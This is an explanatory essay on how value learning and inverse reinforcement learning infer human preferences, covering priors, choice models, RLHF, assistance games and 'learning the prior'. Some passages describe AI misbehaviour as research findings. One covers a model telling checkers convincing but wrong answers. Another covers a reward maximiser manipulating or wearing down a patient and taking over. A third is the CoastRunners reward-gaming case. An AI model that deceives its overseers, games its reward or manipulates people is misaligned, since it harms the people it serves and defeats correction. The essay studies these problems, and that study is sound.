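# Whose judgments of worth and risk AI systems learn, and how value learning infers human preferences

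## How machines infer preferences, and where priors enter

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings, instead of writing it down by hand. Google has used it to learn which routes drivers prefer, and AI companies use it to train chatbots towards answers that people like. The engineering problem goes back to 1964, when Rudolf Kálmán asked how to recover a control system's goal from its behaviour. The plan to give advanced AI human values this way came later. LessWrong, an online forum on AI and rationality, credits it to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that a machine should assign probabilities to many possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) and update those probabilities as it observes more.

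Behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants. Two people can watch a driver take the same road and reach opposite conclusions about the driver's priorities, even if both reason well, because they started with different assumptions about what drivers tend to care about. A machine also needs starting assumptions. Statisticians call these a prior, meaning the weight each hypothesis has before the evidence is considered. Someone chose the prior directly or chose a method that includes one without stating it, and when evidence is thin, the prior can determine the answer.

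### From choices to rewards

Most of this work represents what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, then weighs the candidates:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) · P(R)

R is one candidate reward function, and P(R) is its prior. P(data | R) is the chance of seeing the observed behaviour from someone who wanted R. Multiplying the two for every candidate and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives P(R | data), the weight of each candidate given the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir set the problem up this way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Newer methods such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still need both P(R) and P(data | R).

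Nobody can calculate P(data | R) without a choice model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the choices an observer sees, mistakes included. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often, and the probability rises exponentially with an option's value:

P(choosing c) = exp(β·u(c)) / (the sum of exp(β·u) over all the options)

The value of option c is u(c), and β sets how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows, they almost never miss the best option. With only two options the rule shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which its authors published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

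P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Only the difference in value counts, so adding ten points to both options changes nothing.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential rule by supposing that a person does not always find the best option but on average gets within some margin of it. Of the rules that fit this description, the exponential one assumes the least beyond it, and a wider margin means a lower β. Ramachandran and Amir justified the rule more simply, saying that it fits their assumptions and is easy to work with. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called Ramachandran and Amir's formula ad hoc and "probably the weakest point in this approach". Their own version keeps an exponential rule but adds a second prior, on β, to represent uncertainty about how well the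 person chooses as well as what the person wants.

The sum in the formula also implicitly assumes which options the person had. These are clear when a rater compares two robot movements on a screen, but when someone grabs the off switch, an engineer has to specify the alternative, presumably letting the robot continue. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and the off switch, if someone specifies the options each time. They also warn that a wrong model of the human can leave a robot with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

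### Two trips by the safe route

Suppose a person can drive home by a safe road or a fast one, and takes the safe road twice. One hypothesis is that they value safety, which makes the safe road better by 1 unit of utility. The other is that they value speed, which makes the fast road better by the same amount. In this example, β = 1.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a 73% chance of taking the safe road on any one trip under the safety hypothesis, and 27% under the speed hypothesis. Each safe trip therefore favours safety by a factor of e, about 2.7, and two safe trips favour it by e², about 7.4 to 1. Using the same formula on the same two trips, an observer who began with even odds now puts 88% on safety, while one who began 95% sure that the person valued speed puts only 28% on it.

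The choice model matters just as much, as the probability of "values safety" after two safe trips shows:

| Prior | β = 0.1 (erratic chooser) | β = 1 | β = 3 (reliable chooser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% safety, 50% speed | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5% safety, 95% speed | 6% | 28% | 96% |

An observer who thinks people choose carelessly learns almost nothing from the trips, while one who thinks they choose reliably can drop a strong prior after two.

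A common reply is that priors matter less as data accumulate. That is true here if the model is right. A third safe trip would bring even the sceptical observer to 51%, and ten would leave hardly any doubt. But if the person drives home by habit, the tenth trip adds no new evidence, even though the formula counts it as if it did. If roadworks had closed the fast road, none of the trips would be evidence of what the person prefers. And no number of trips can separate two hypotheses that predict the same trips, which is a general problem.

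### Who picks the prior

The simplest prior treats all candidates alike. *Showing versus Doing* (2016), on teaching by demonstration, always uses a uniform prior. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a method for inferring the objective a language model appears to follow, combines the Bradley-Terry model with a prior on each feature's weight, a bell curve centred on zero. The paper explains this prior as an initial belief that no feature matters more than any other.

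Equal weights are neutral only relative to a list of hypotheses that someone drew up. In the driver example, suppose we split "values speed" into "hates being late" and "enjoys driving fast", each with the same prediction as the original. After two safe trips, starting with equal weights on the three hypotheses puts 79% on safety, compared with 88% when there were two, even though the driver's behavior is the same.

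Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior to suit the problem. They propose a uniform prior for a researcher with no opinion, a prior concentrated near zero if most situations probably carry little reward either way, and one that favours extremes for tasks with a few valuable goals. In one experiment, they generated simple adventure games with treasure, guards and locked doors, and used a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards. Inference with this prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than inference with the uninformed priors. This is good evidence that background knowledge helps when it is correct. The researchers could check the results because they knew the games' true rewards, but they usually can't do this with a person.

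They also proved that an earlier, well-known algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. This holds whenever the observer knows the person's full behaviour and that behaviour is optimal. So using a method can amount to assuming a prior, even if its users never stated one.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a working system that Google's researchers trained on 110 million trips by people using live navigation, to try to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The researchers note that many reward functions fit the same trips, so any method has to add a constraint to get a single answer. Learning started from penalties that people had already tuned by hand for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers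 also threw out trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length. These steps are all reasonable, but they depend on people's judgments about which roads are bad or which journeys count.

The system's suggested driving route matched the driver's real one exactly about 50% of the time worldwide, up from 43% with the hand-tuned penalties. But a learned reward does not always reflect a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the system compensated by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. The researchers expect that, even after filtering, the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. A driver's choice of road also does not show what the people living along it would prefer.

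### Ratings and language models

The same mathematics reached far more people through language models. These models are first pretrained to predict large amounts of text, after which they can continue a sentence but don't reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic procedure for the next stage. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then show people, called raters, alternative answers to the same request and ask which is better. To build a reward model from these comparisons, they take a language model (the base model), add a small component that outputs one score per answer, and adjust the whole model until the Bradley-Terry formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. Finally, they use trial and error to shift the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This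 procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now one part of a longer training process that also includes rewards for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

Much of the information in raters' judgments is lost before a model learns from them. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly record only which answer won. The winning answer may not be good or even correct, since it only has to beat the other one. Lambert observes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number. Some comparisons now come from AI systems instead of people, and the mix used for the latest models is not public. "Human feedback" is therefore a less accurate description than it was, and it is harder for outsiders to tell whose judgments were used.

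### Three things called a prior

Developers train a reward model by finding the scores that best fit the comparisons, without including a prior, P(R). When people speak of such a model's "priors", they mean something other than the term in Bayes' rule.

When Bayes' rule is used to infer preferences, the prior is a set of weights over possible reward functions that expresses a belief about what people want. A researcher writes the prior down, so a critic can object to it and rerun the calculation with a different one.

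A base rate is the frequency of something in past records, such as the share of borrowers who failed to repay. It describes events, not wants. Anyone with the records can recount it, though the count depends on what the record-keepers chose to write down. Base rates can serve as priors in Bayes' rule, which is partly why people confuse the two. If 95 of every 100 earlier drivers cared most about speed, an engineer might well assign a 95% probability that the next one does too. This is a sensible forecast about a stranger, but it also means that a driver who has chosen safety on both of two opportunities still looks 72% likely to care more about speed, because of what other people wanted.

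With language models, "prior" usually means the tendencies that a pretrained model brings to later training. No one writes these down as probabilities. They come from the text and the training method, and developers find them by testing. For example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models differ in their values even after training on the same data. Of the three, this kind of prior is the hardest to inspect and the easiest to introduce by accident.

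### What someone deserves, what might happen, and how much it matters

A choice can reflect several kinds of judgment at once. Suppose a friend asks to borrow your car for the weekend, and you think there is a 2% chance that it comes back with a dent. That probability is a risk estimate. Your neighbour agrees about the 2% and the cost of the repair, but would never lend a car at those odds, while you would. The two of you differ in risk attitude, which is how much weight you give to bad or uncertain outcomes once the probabilities are fixed. You also remember that this friend drove you to hospital last month, and feel that they deserve the favour. That is a judgment about desert, which is what a person merits because of what they have done or are like.

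The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides a claim of this kind into the deserver (your friend), the thing deserved (the loan of the car) and the basis for deserving it (the drive to hospital). It also distinguishes desert from entitlement, which depends on a rule or institution. Your friend has no contract for the car and so isn't entitled to it, but may still deserve it.

In the standard decision theory model that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out, a person has one function for how likely outcomes are and another for how good they would be, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average value. An observer sees only the act. If you refuse to lend a friend your car, you may think your friend drives badly, dread any dent, or feel that you owe your friend nothing. A machine that learns from the refusal has to attribute it to one of these reasons,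 and its choice model usually does so before any data arrive. A wrong attribution matters because new facts about your friend's driving could correct a bad risk estimate, but they have no bearing on whether you owe your friend a favour.

These problems recur in eight settings: one person's observed behaviour, models trained on human judgments of plausibility, risk scores in courts and hospitals, kidney allocation, reward models, the value language models put on lives in different countries, pooled ratings from many people, and AI agents that take risks on someone else's behalf.

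## Inferring one person's preferences from behaviour

Value learning should be easiest with only one person, because the machine does not have to settle conflicts between people's preferences. It observes what the person does, infers what they want and helps them get it. But people make mistakes, and a mistake can look exactly like an unusual preference.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, and a designer decides what earns it. This is easy in chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is much harder to write down a reward for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots. A slightly wrong reward can also lead to behaviour the designer did not want. In the boat-racing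 game CoastRunners, a program scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the rules of an environment and a record of what someone does in it to infer the reward that person is pursuing. They hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could do a task well without a hand-written goal. A reward is usually much shorter to describe than what someone does in every situation, and it carries over better to new situations. If a road closes, a program that has learned that a driver hates hills can plan another route, while one that only copies the driver's turns has no basis for choosing one.

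Their original method picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, later researchers mostly moved to the noisily rational choice model.

Even a sensible person's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous. Someone who walks to a bus stop every morning may want to get to work, or may just like walking to that spot. Rawat and Rust give a general way to construct such rival explanations, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how likely the person is to take it. The noisily rational model then reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants, because this reward counts everything they expect to happen later as part of the reward for the present action. The model keeps predicting well until the environment changes, for example when the bus stop moves. Researchers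 can sometimes determine the reward up to a constant by watching the same person in two environments with sufficiently different rules, but only if they already know how the person turns wants into actions.

### The assistance game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell combined watching a person and helping them into one problem, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person and asks questions. Since the machine can only do well if the person does, it has a reason to learn about the reward before acting. The person also has a reason to teach the machine, for instance by demonstrating something slowly and clearly instead of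 in the quickest way.

Uncertainty about what a person wants makes a machine more cautious. Suppose an assistant could move you to an earlier flight, and it estimates a 60% chance that this would leave you 10 units better off and a 40% chance that it would leave you 10 units worse off. Rebooking without asking has an expected value of 2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Asking first has an expected value of 6, because you would refuse if the change were bad for you. The assistant should therefore ask, unless the interruption itself would leave you more than 4 units worse off. The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let someone switch it off, but only if it is uncertain of its goal, because it can then treat the attempt as evidence that it is doing something they don't want.

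This is a serious advantage over a fixed, hand-written goal, and I think the strongest case for the approach also includes how mistakes can be corrected. An inferred reward is explicit, so if a machine has wrongly inferred that you care more about price than about sleep, someone can in principle look up the two weights, tell you, and let you object. Human helpers also act on guesses about what other people want, but most of those guesses are never written down. Learning a reward also lets a machine do better than the person it learned from, whereas copying their behaviour would reproduce their errors.

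But the calculation assumed that you always answer correctly. If you gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking you would be worth no more than rebooking without asking. An assistant that was 99% sure would gain nothing by consulting someone who errs more than 1% of the time. How far the assistant should defer therefore depends on how reliable it thinks the person is, and it needs some way to estimate that.

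### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot come from behaviour alone. They split a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and panic. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

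p(R) = π

The machine must infer p and R from the policy π alone. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the machine has the complete policy, so further observation would add no information.

A machine that makes no assumptions about a person's planner, the process that turns their reward into behaviour, can't recover that reward from their behaviour. Every possible reward fits what the machine observes, because a planner could ignore the reward and output the same behaviour regardless.

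Suppose a patient, Ruth, has refused a hip replacement every time a doctor has offered it. Three strange explanations fit everything she does:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her refusals mean nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational, and refusing is exactly what she wants |
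| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. Nobody would believe that they describe a real patient, but they lead to very different actions. A machine that accepted the indifferent pair would treat anything it did to Ruth as equally good. One that accepted the greedy pair would help her repeat all her mistakes, and one that accepted the anti-greedy pair would operate on her.

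The possible harm is large. Regret is the gap between the best result a person could have had, measured by their own reward, and the result they got. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. In Ruth's case, suppose operating and not operating can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the machine picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the machine always operates, or never does, Ruth's true reward might be one that produces this regret. Deciding by a coin toss lowers the worst expected regret to 1, half of the maximum, and no other policy can lower it further.

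### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works for inferring preferences from behaviour, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner-reward pair that fits Ruth's behaviour becomes a program for generating that behaviour once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each degenerate pair consists of that shortest program plus a line or two of code, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

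A sensible account of Ruth must also specify which of her actions are errors and how bad they are. People's biases are messy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need a number for every such quirk. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible explanations longer than degenerate ones, but they state it as a conjecture because nobody can write down a full sensible explanation and measure its length.

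They have a firmer result about opposite preferences. If every reward in a sensible account of Ruth is reversed, and the planner is also reversed so that it aims for the worst outcome, the two changes cancel out and the account predicts the same behaviour. The new account is barely longer than the old one, so simplicity cannot distinguish a woman who wants to walk without pain from one who wants the pain but is extremely bad at getting it.

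The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes one character. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages that can express their basic operations briefly, which seems fair. The argument for simplicity still fails if running time counts as well as length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because one of the two is already trivial in every degenerate pair.

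This result means only that a machine needs more than behaviour and simplicity to infer preferences. It also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Existing methods already make such assumptions. A noisily rational choice model, for example, rules out both that Ruth wants nothing and that she wants the opposite of what she does. But it also treats every systematic mistake as a preference.

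### Three ordinary readings of a refusal

The explanations that matter in a hospital are more ordinary. Ruth may have thought it over and decided that she would rather live with the pain than go through surgery and months of recovery. She may want the operation but panic whenever it gets close. Or she may wrongly believe that most hip replacements fail. A good doctor would accept her decision in the first case, help her with her fear in the second and explain the actual failure rate in the third.

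A machine in an assistance game could ask Ruth what she wants, which is better than guessing and would often be enough. But her answers are also behaviour that the machine has to interpret. If she says at home that she wants the operation and refuses it in hospital, someone has to decide which answer to believe. We tend to trust the one she gave calmly at home, but others might say that people only discover what they want when the choice is real. More observation won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what should count as her preference.

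The split between planner and reward also matters for manipulation. A shop that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they love the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the customers' reward may instead have stayed the same while the advertisement pushed them to act against it. They also show that a machine can expect to gain from pushing people this way if it assigns even a small probability to some reward that is very easy to satisfy. If a person is already irrational, a machine that aims only to maximize that person's reward does best by taking over. For Ruth, that could mean a system that wears her down until she agrees, then counts her agreement as a success.

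### Assumptions that people share

People interpret each other every day despite the theorem. They largely agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgment. Armstrong builds on this agreement in a LessWrong post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He argues that people already share the necessary assumptions, so a machine could take them from us instead of deriving them from first principles.

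Commenters on the post objected that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, since both have to be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong accepted this and proposed looking inside the head as well. In his example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to lose to him. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or poor. Two programs can therefore behave identically but encode different preferences. Reading the code gets round the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. But nobody can read a human brain this way, and one commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to within ten years.

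I find the appeal to shared assumptions convincing for easy cases but weaker where it matters most. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ruth's surgeon may see a misunderstanding where her daughter sees fear. A machine that learns from surgeons how to interpret patients will learn the surgeons' view of which refusals are mistakes, and patients who refuse for unfamiliar reasons are the most likely to look irrational.

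### Learning people's mistakes from data

Another response is to learn the planner from examples, so that nobody has to specify people's biases by hand. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this would be useful with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine with the wrong model of the student's biases might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

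Researchers simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about the chance of slipping. Others planned perfectly, and each type also had a version that chose noisily. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn how each type planned. In one version of the experiment, the network was given 7,000 examples with known rewards before it inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, it was given no known rewards but started out as an approximately optimal planner.

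On average, a machine using rewards inferred with the help of known examples got 89.5% of the maximum possible reward, and one using rewards inferred without them got about 86%. Assuming that everyone was noisily rational gave 80%, and assuming that everyone was optimal gave 67%, so learning the mistakes helped. But the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced the reward it obtained. When the simulated person really was optimal, an exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network. The exact planner got only about 9%, though, when the person was noisily rational.

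Without known rewards or a near-optimal planner to start from, the method got close to 0%. Most of its success therefore depended on assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want. That is reasonable to assume of someone crossing a grid, but harder to assume of Ruth, because her doctors disagree about whether she is good at getting what she wants. Known rewards aren't available in her case either, since no one has 7,000 examples of patients whose true preferences are known.

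### False beliefs

If Ruth refuses because she thinks that hip replacements usually fail, her goal may be quite ordinary. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a way to separate goals from beliefs when someone compares short sequences of events. The usual method scores each sequence by the rewards within it. They add a term for what the person expects to happen afterwards:

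score = (the sum of rewards in the sequence) + V(the final state)

A chess player may prefer a sequence that captures the opponent's queen. V lets a machine learn that the player only wants to win and thinks the capture will help. Without V, the machine might infer that the player likes capturing queens for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and a value function V together fit all of a person's comparisons, the reward function matches the person's long-run preferences, even if their beliefs are false. The proof assumes that some reward function represents what the person wants over the long run, and that they judge each sequence they compare by imagining how it would continue under one consistent picture of the world. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could walk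 through a wall and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Learning was faster when both sequences ended in the same place, because the person's expectations about the future then cancel out. A doctor could do the same with Ruth by asking whether she would choose a hip replacement if she knew that she would walk well afterwards. If she still says no, doubts about success are not the reason. The method would help less with fear, which may have little to do with what she expects to happen. It also does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes something about both what people want and how those wants shape their comparisons.

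A machine can also be wrong about which options someone thought they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A machine that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, Ruth may not know that she could have the operation without a general anaesthetic.

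In their simulations, such errors were often harmless, with a median regret of zero for every type they tested. The worst results came when the machine's list of options only partly overlapped with the person's and the person never had the best option. The machine could then become confident of the opposite of the truth. This seems a realistic danger in medicine, where the system's list is likely to come from the hospital and the patient's from whatever someone explained to her.

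### Working from one value to another

No one can demonstrate everything they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the cousin near one. We infer this from other things people want, such as staying healthy. Much of what we value is a means to something else, so a machine that knew some of a person's values and beliefs could work out many others.

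The proposed formula adds the value a person places on an outcome for its own sake to the difference they think it makes to everything else they care about. Suppose that catching flu would be 100 units worse for Miriam than avoiding it, and she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 units to her, even if she places no value on the injection itself. An ordinary reward function might record only that she likes being vaccinated, which would not help predict what she would think of a flu drug.

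This would help with Ruth. If she has given up swimming with great regret, takes painkillers every day and has asked about stairlifts, she probably wants to move without pain, and her refusals look more like fear or misunderstanding. I think a thoughtful relative would reason this way. But it assumes that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly, which is the same kind of assumption the other methods need. Reversing a whole set of connected values, along with the planner, would fit her behaviour just as well.

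De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it is nearly harmless. The machine could help them smoke, or give them what they would want if they knew the facts. Even a perfect account of the smoker's values and beliefs would not settle this, so whoever builds the machine has to choose. That choice determines whether Ruth's mistaken refusal counts as a refusal.

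### People who are still finding out

All of this assumes that people already know what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who don't, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they love thrillers. A machine sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

The first assumption is only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The machine can then learn what the viewer likes best by predicting that they want whatever they chose last. Its total shortfall is at most the viewer's own plus one unit. But it cannot learn how the viewer feels about everything else. Someone who always picks thrillers may dislike all other films or like every genre equally, and their choices would be the same in both cases.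 The proof uses this example in abstract form to show that, for any method, there is a viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

A machine can infer more if the viewer is noisily rational and their estimate of their own tastes gradually becomes accurate. Such a viewer occasionally chooses comedies and westerns, so the machine can learn how these rank, and it can recover the whole reward by counting how often the viewer picks each genre. If the viewer learns at a typical rate, the total error grows only with the square root of time, so the average error shrinks. The guarantee is weak for options that people hardly ever choose. A machine may also be able to predict how often such a viewer will pick each option, with similarly small errors, but this is still a conjecture.

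A person's lapses can be more informative than their consistency, provided that the lapses follow the exponential rule. Because Ruth never lapses, a machine could learn from her record that she prefers refusing to having the operation on offer, but not whether she was close to accepting. A doctor would want to know that if a gentler operation became available. Ruth also can't find out by trial and error whether she would be glad to have a new hip. These guarantees suit choices that people make often and with little at stake, unlike major surgery.

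### Learning altruism from two groups

Inverse reinforcement learning has also produced values that people can inspect and compare. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, published in PLOS One, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a machine could learn a group's level of altruism by watching its members play a game.

The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player ran a kitchen, earning 10 points for every onion soup delivered in a 60-second round. A second chef, in a neighbouring kitchen, had to walk further for onions and signalled for help. Players could pass an onion across a small bridge, but this left them less time to earn points. Players did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

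In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers used data from this round to train one reward function for each group. They also trained two for comparison, one only on examples of sharing and the other only on examples of not sharing. In the simplified reward they used for a new task, having a resource yourself was worth 1. The other person having it was worth 0.27 based on the Latino group's data and 0.08 based on the White group's.

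They then placed the trained agents in six new kitchens and in a different game, where an agent with a good income could give money to a poorer one. The agent trained on Latino participants had a stronger preference for sharing in every kitchen, and it donated more often. Nobody in the study had shown the agents how to donate money, so this demonstrates that a learned reward can guide behaviour in a new task where a copy of behaviour can't. The reward is also unusually easy to inspect, since anyone can see the 0.27 and the 0.08 and argue about them.

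But the researchers supplied much of what made this possible. They chose the features the reward could depend on and decided by hand that an onion in the first game corresponded to money in the second. They did not test whether Latino and White people would differ in the donation game as the agents did, and they did not measure what participants believed or intended. A player might have shared out of kindness, because the signal was annoying, or in the hope that the other chef would return the favour. In the learned weight, all of these count as caring about the other person.

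The two groups also overlapped considerably. Their averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21. Many White participants must have shared more than many Latino participants, and an agent that used a group's average to predict an individual's sharing would misjudge those people. The groups differed in gender too, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants. The researchers list gender and political leaning as possible influences to study. Participants received a flat fee, so sharing lost them points but didn't reduce their pay.

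The later rounds raise a further doubt about what the agents learned. In the second round, everyone moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them met a chef who helped and half met one who never did. When they returned to the easy side in the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than before, and the others did not. If the researchers had trained their agents on the third round, they would probably have got different numbers for the same people, and they would have had to decide which round showed what the participants valued.

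## Training a model to apply human judgments of plausibility

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that someone must supply assumptions before a machine can interpret behaviour. In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed getting assumptions from people by asking how plausible they find them. He was writing about prediction in general, which includes predicting what people want.

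The proposal responds to a worry about how neural networks handle cases unlike any of the labelled examples they learned from. Many rules usually fit the examples equally well, and the network's design and details of its training determine which one it learns. In effect, the network has a prior that nobody chose and that can differ greatly from what a sensible person would assume.

Christiano thinks this could be dangerous as well as inefficient. Suppose a company trains a system to answer questions about the effects of its plans, and people can check only some of the answers. A system that tells the truth and one that tells the checkers whatever they will accept can get the same score on every question that people can check. If pleasing the checkers is the simpler rule to learn, the company may end up with a system that gives convincing but wrong answers to the questions people can't check.

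### The steps

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, later restated it in a simpler form under the name imitative generalisation. It works like this:

1. A search procedure proposes a text, z, containing background claims about the subject.
2. People judge how plausible z is before considering the data. They will probably find it easier to say which of two texts is more plausible than to give a number, and a model can learn to predict their verdicts.
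3. People take z as given and say how likely each known label is, one example at a time. A model learns to predict these answers too, since there may be billions of examples.
4. The search keeps the z with the highest total score.
5. People use the winning z to label a random sample of the new cases. A model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score in step 4 is

log P(z) + (the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all the examples)

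where x is an example, such as a photograph, and y is its label. This is Bayes' rule again, written with logarithms. The hypotheses are now texts instead of reward functions, and people supply both the prior and the likelihood.

Step 5 is meant to keep the network's own prior out of the hard part, which is generalizing from old cases to new ones. People do this with z in front of them, and the model only imitates them on cases from the same pool as its training cases.

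### Huskies on snow

Barnes gives the example of a system that identifies dog breeds. Every husky in the training photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network could learn that a lot of white in the bottom half of a picture means "husky", which would work for huskies on snow but fail for those on grass.

Suppose there are 100 training photographs, and huskies are the only breed that appears on snow. One candidate z describes huskies as large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, and another describes them as dogs on snow. Someone using either rule gives the correct label a probability of 95% on every photograph. Both rules then have a log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1, so the data don't favor either one.

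A vet finds the wolf-like rule fairly plausible (10%) and the snow rule silly (0.1%). A sled driver from a place where people call any dog that works in the snow a husky gives the wolf-like rule 1% and the snow rule 5%.

| Judge | "Wolf-like dogs" | "Dogs on snow" | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | −2.3 − 5.1 = −7.4 | −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0 | Wolf-like dogs |
| Sled driver | −4.6 − 5.1 = −9.7 | −3.0 − 5.1 = −8.1 | Dogs on snow |

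When the rules fit equally well, a judge who finds the snow rule even slightly more plausible will choose it. If one rule fits better, a judge will choose the other only if its advantage in plausibility is greater than the difference in fit. Suppose three of the photographs are so blurred that someone looking for a wolf-like dog gives the right label a probability of only 50%, while someone looking for snow still gives it 95%. That favours the snow rule by a factor of (0.95/0.5)³, or about 7. The vet, who finds the wolf-like rule 100 times as plausible, would still choose it, but a judge who found it only five times as plausible would not.

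Better data could also outweigh the sled driver's judgment. Suppose the training data included one photograph of a husky on grass, which someone using the snow rule would label correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for someone using the wolf-like rule. The photograph would favour the wolf-like rule by 19 to 1, more than outweighing the driver's 5 to 1 preference for the snow rule. But the scheme is designed for cases where the training data include no such photograph.

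### Whose plausibility?

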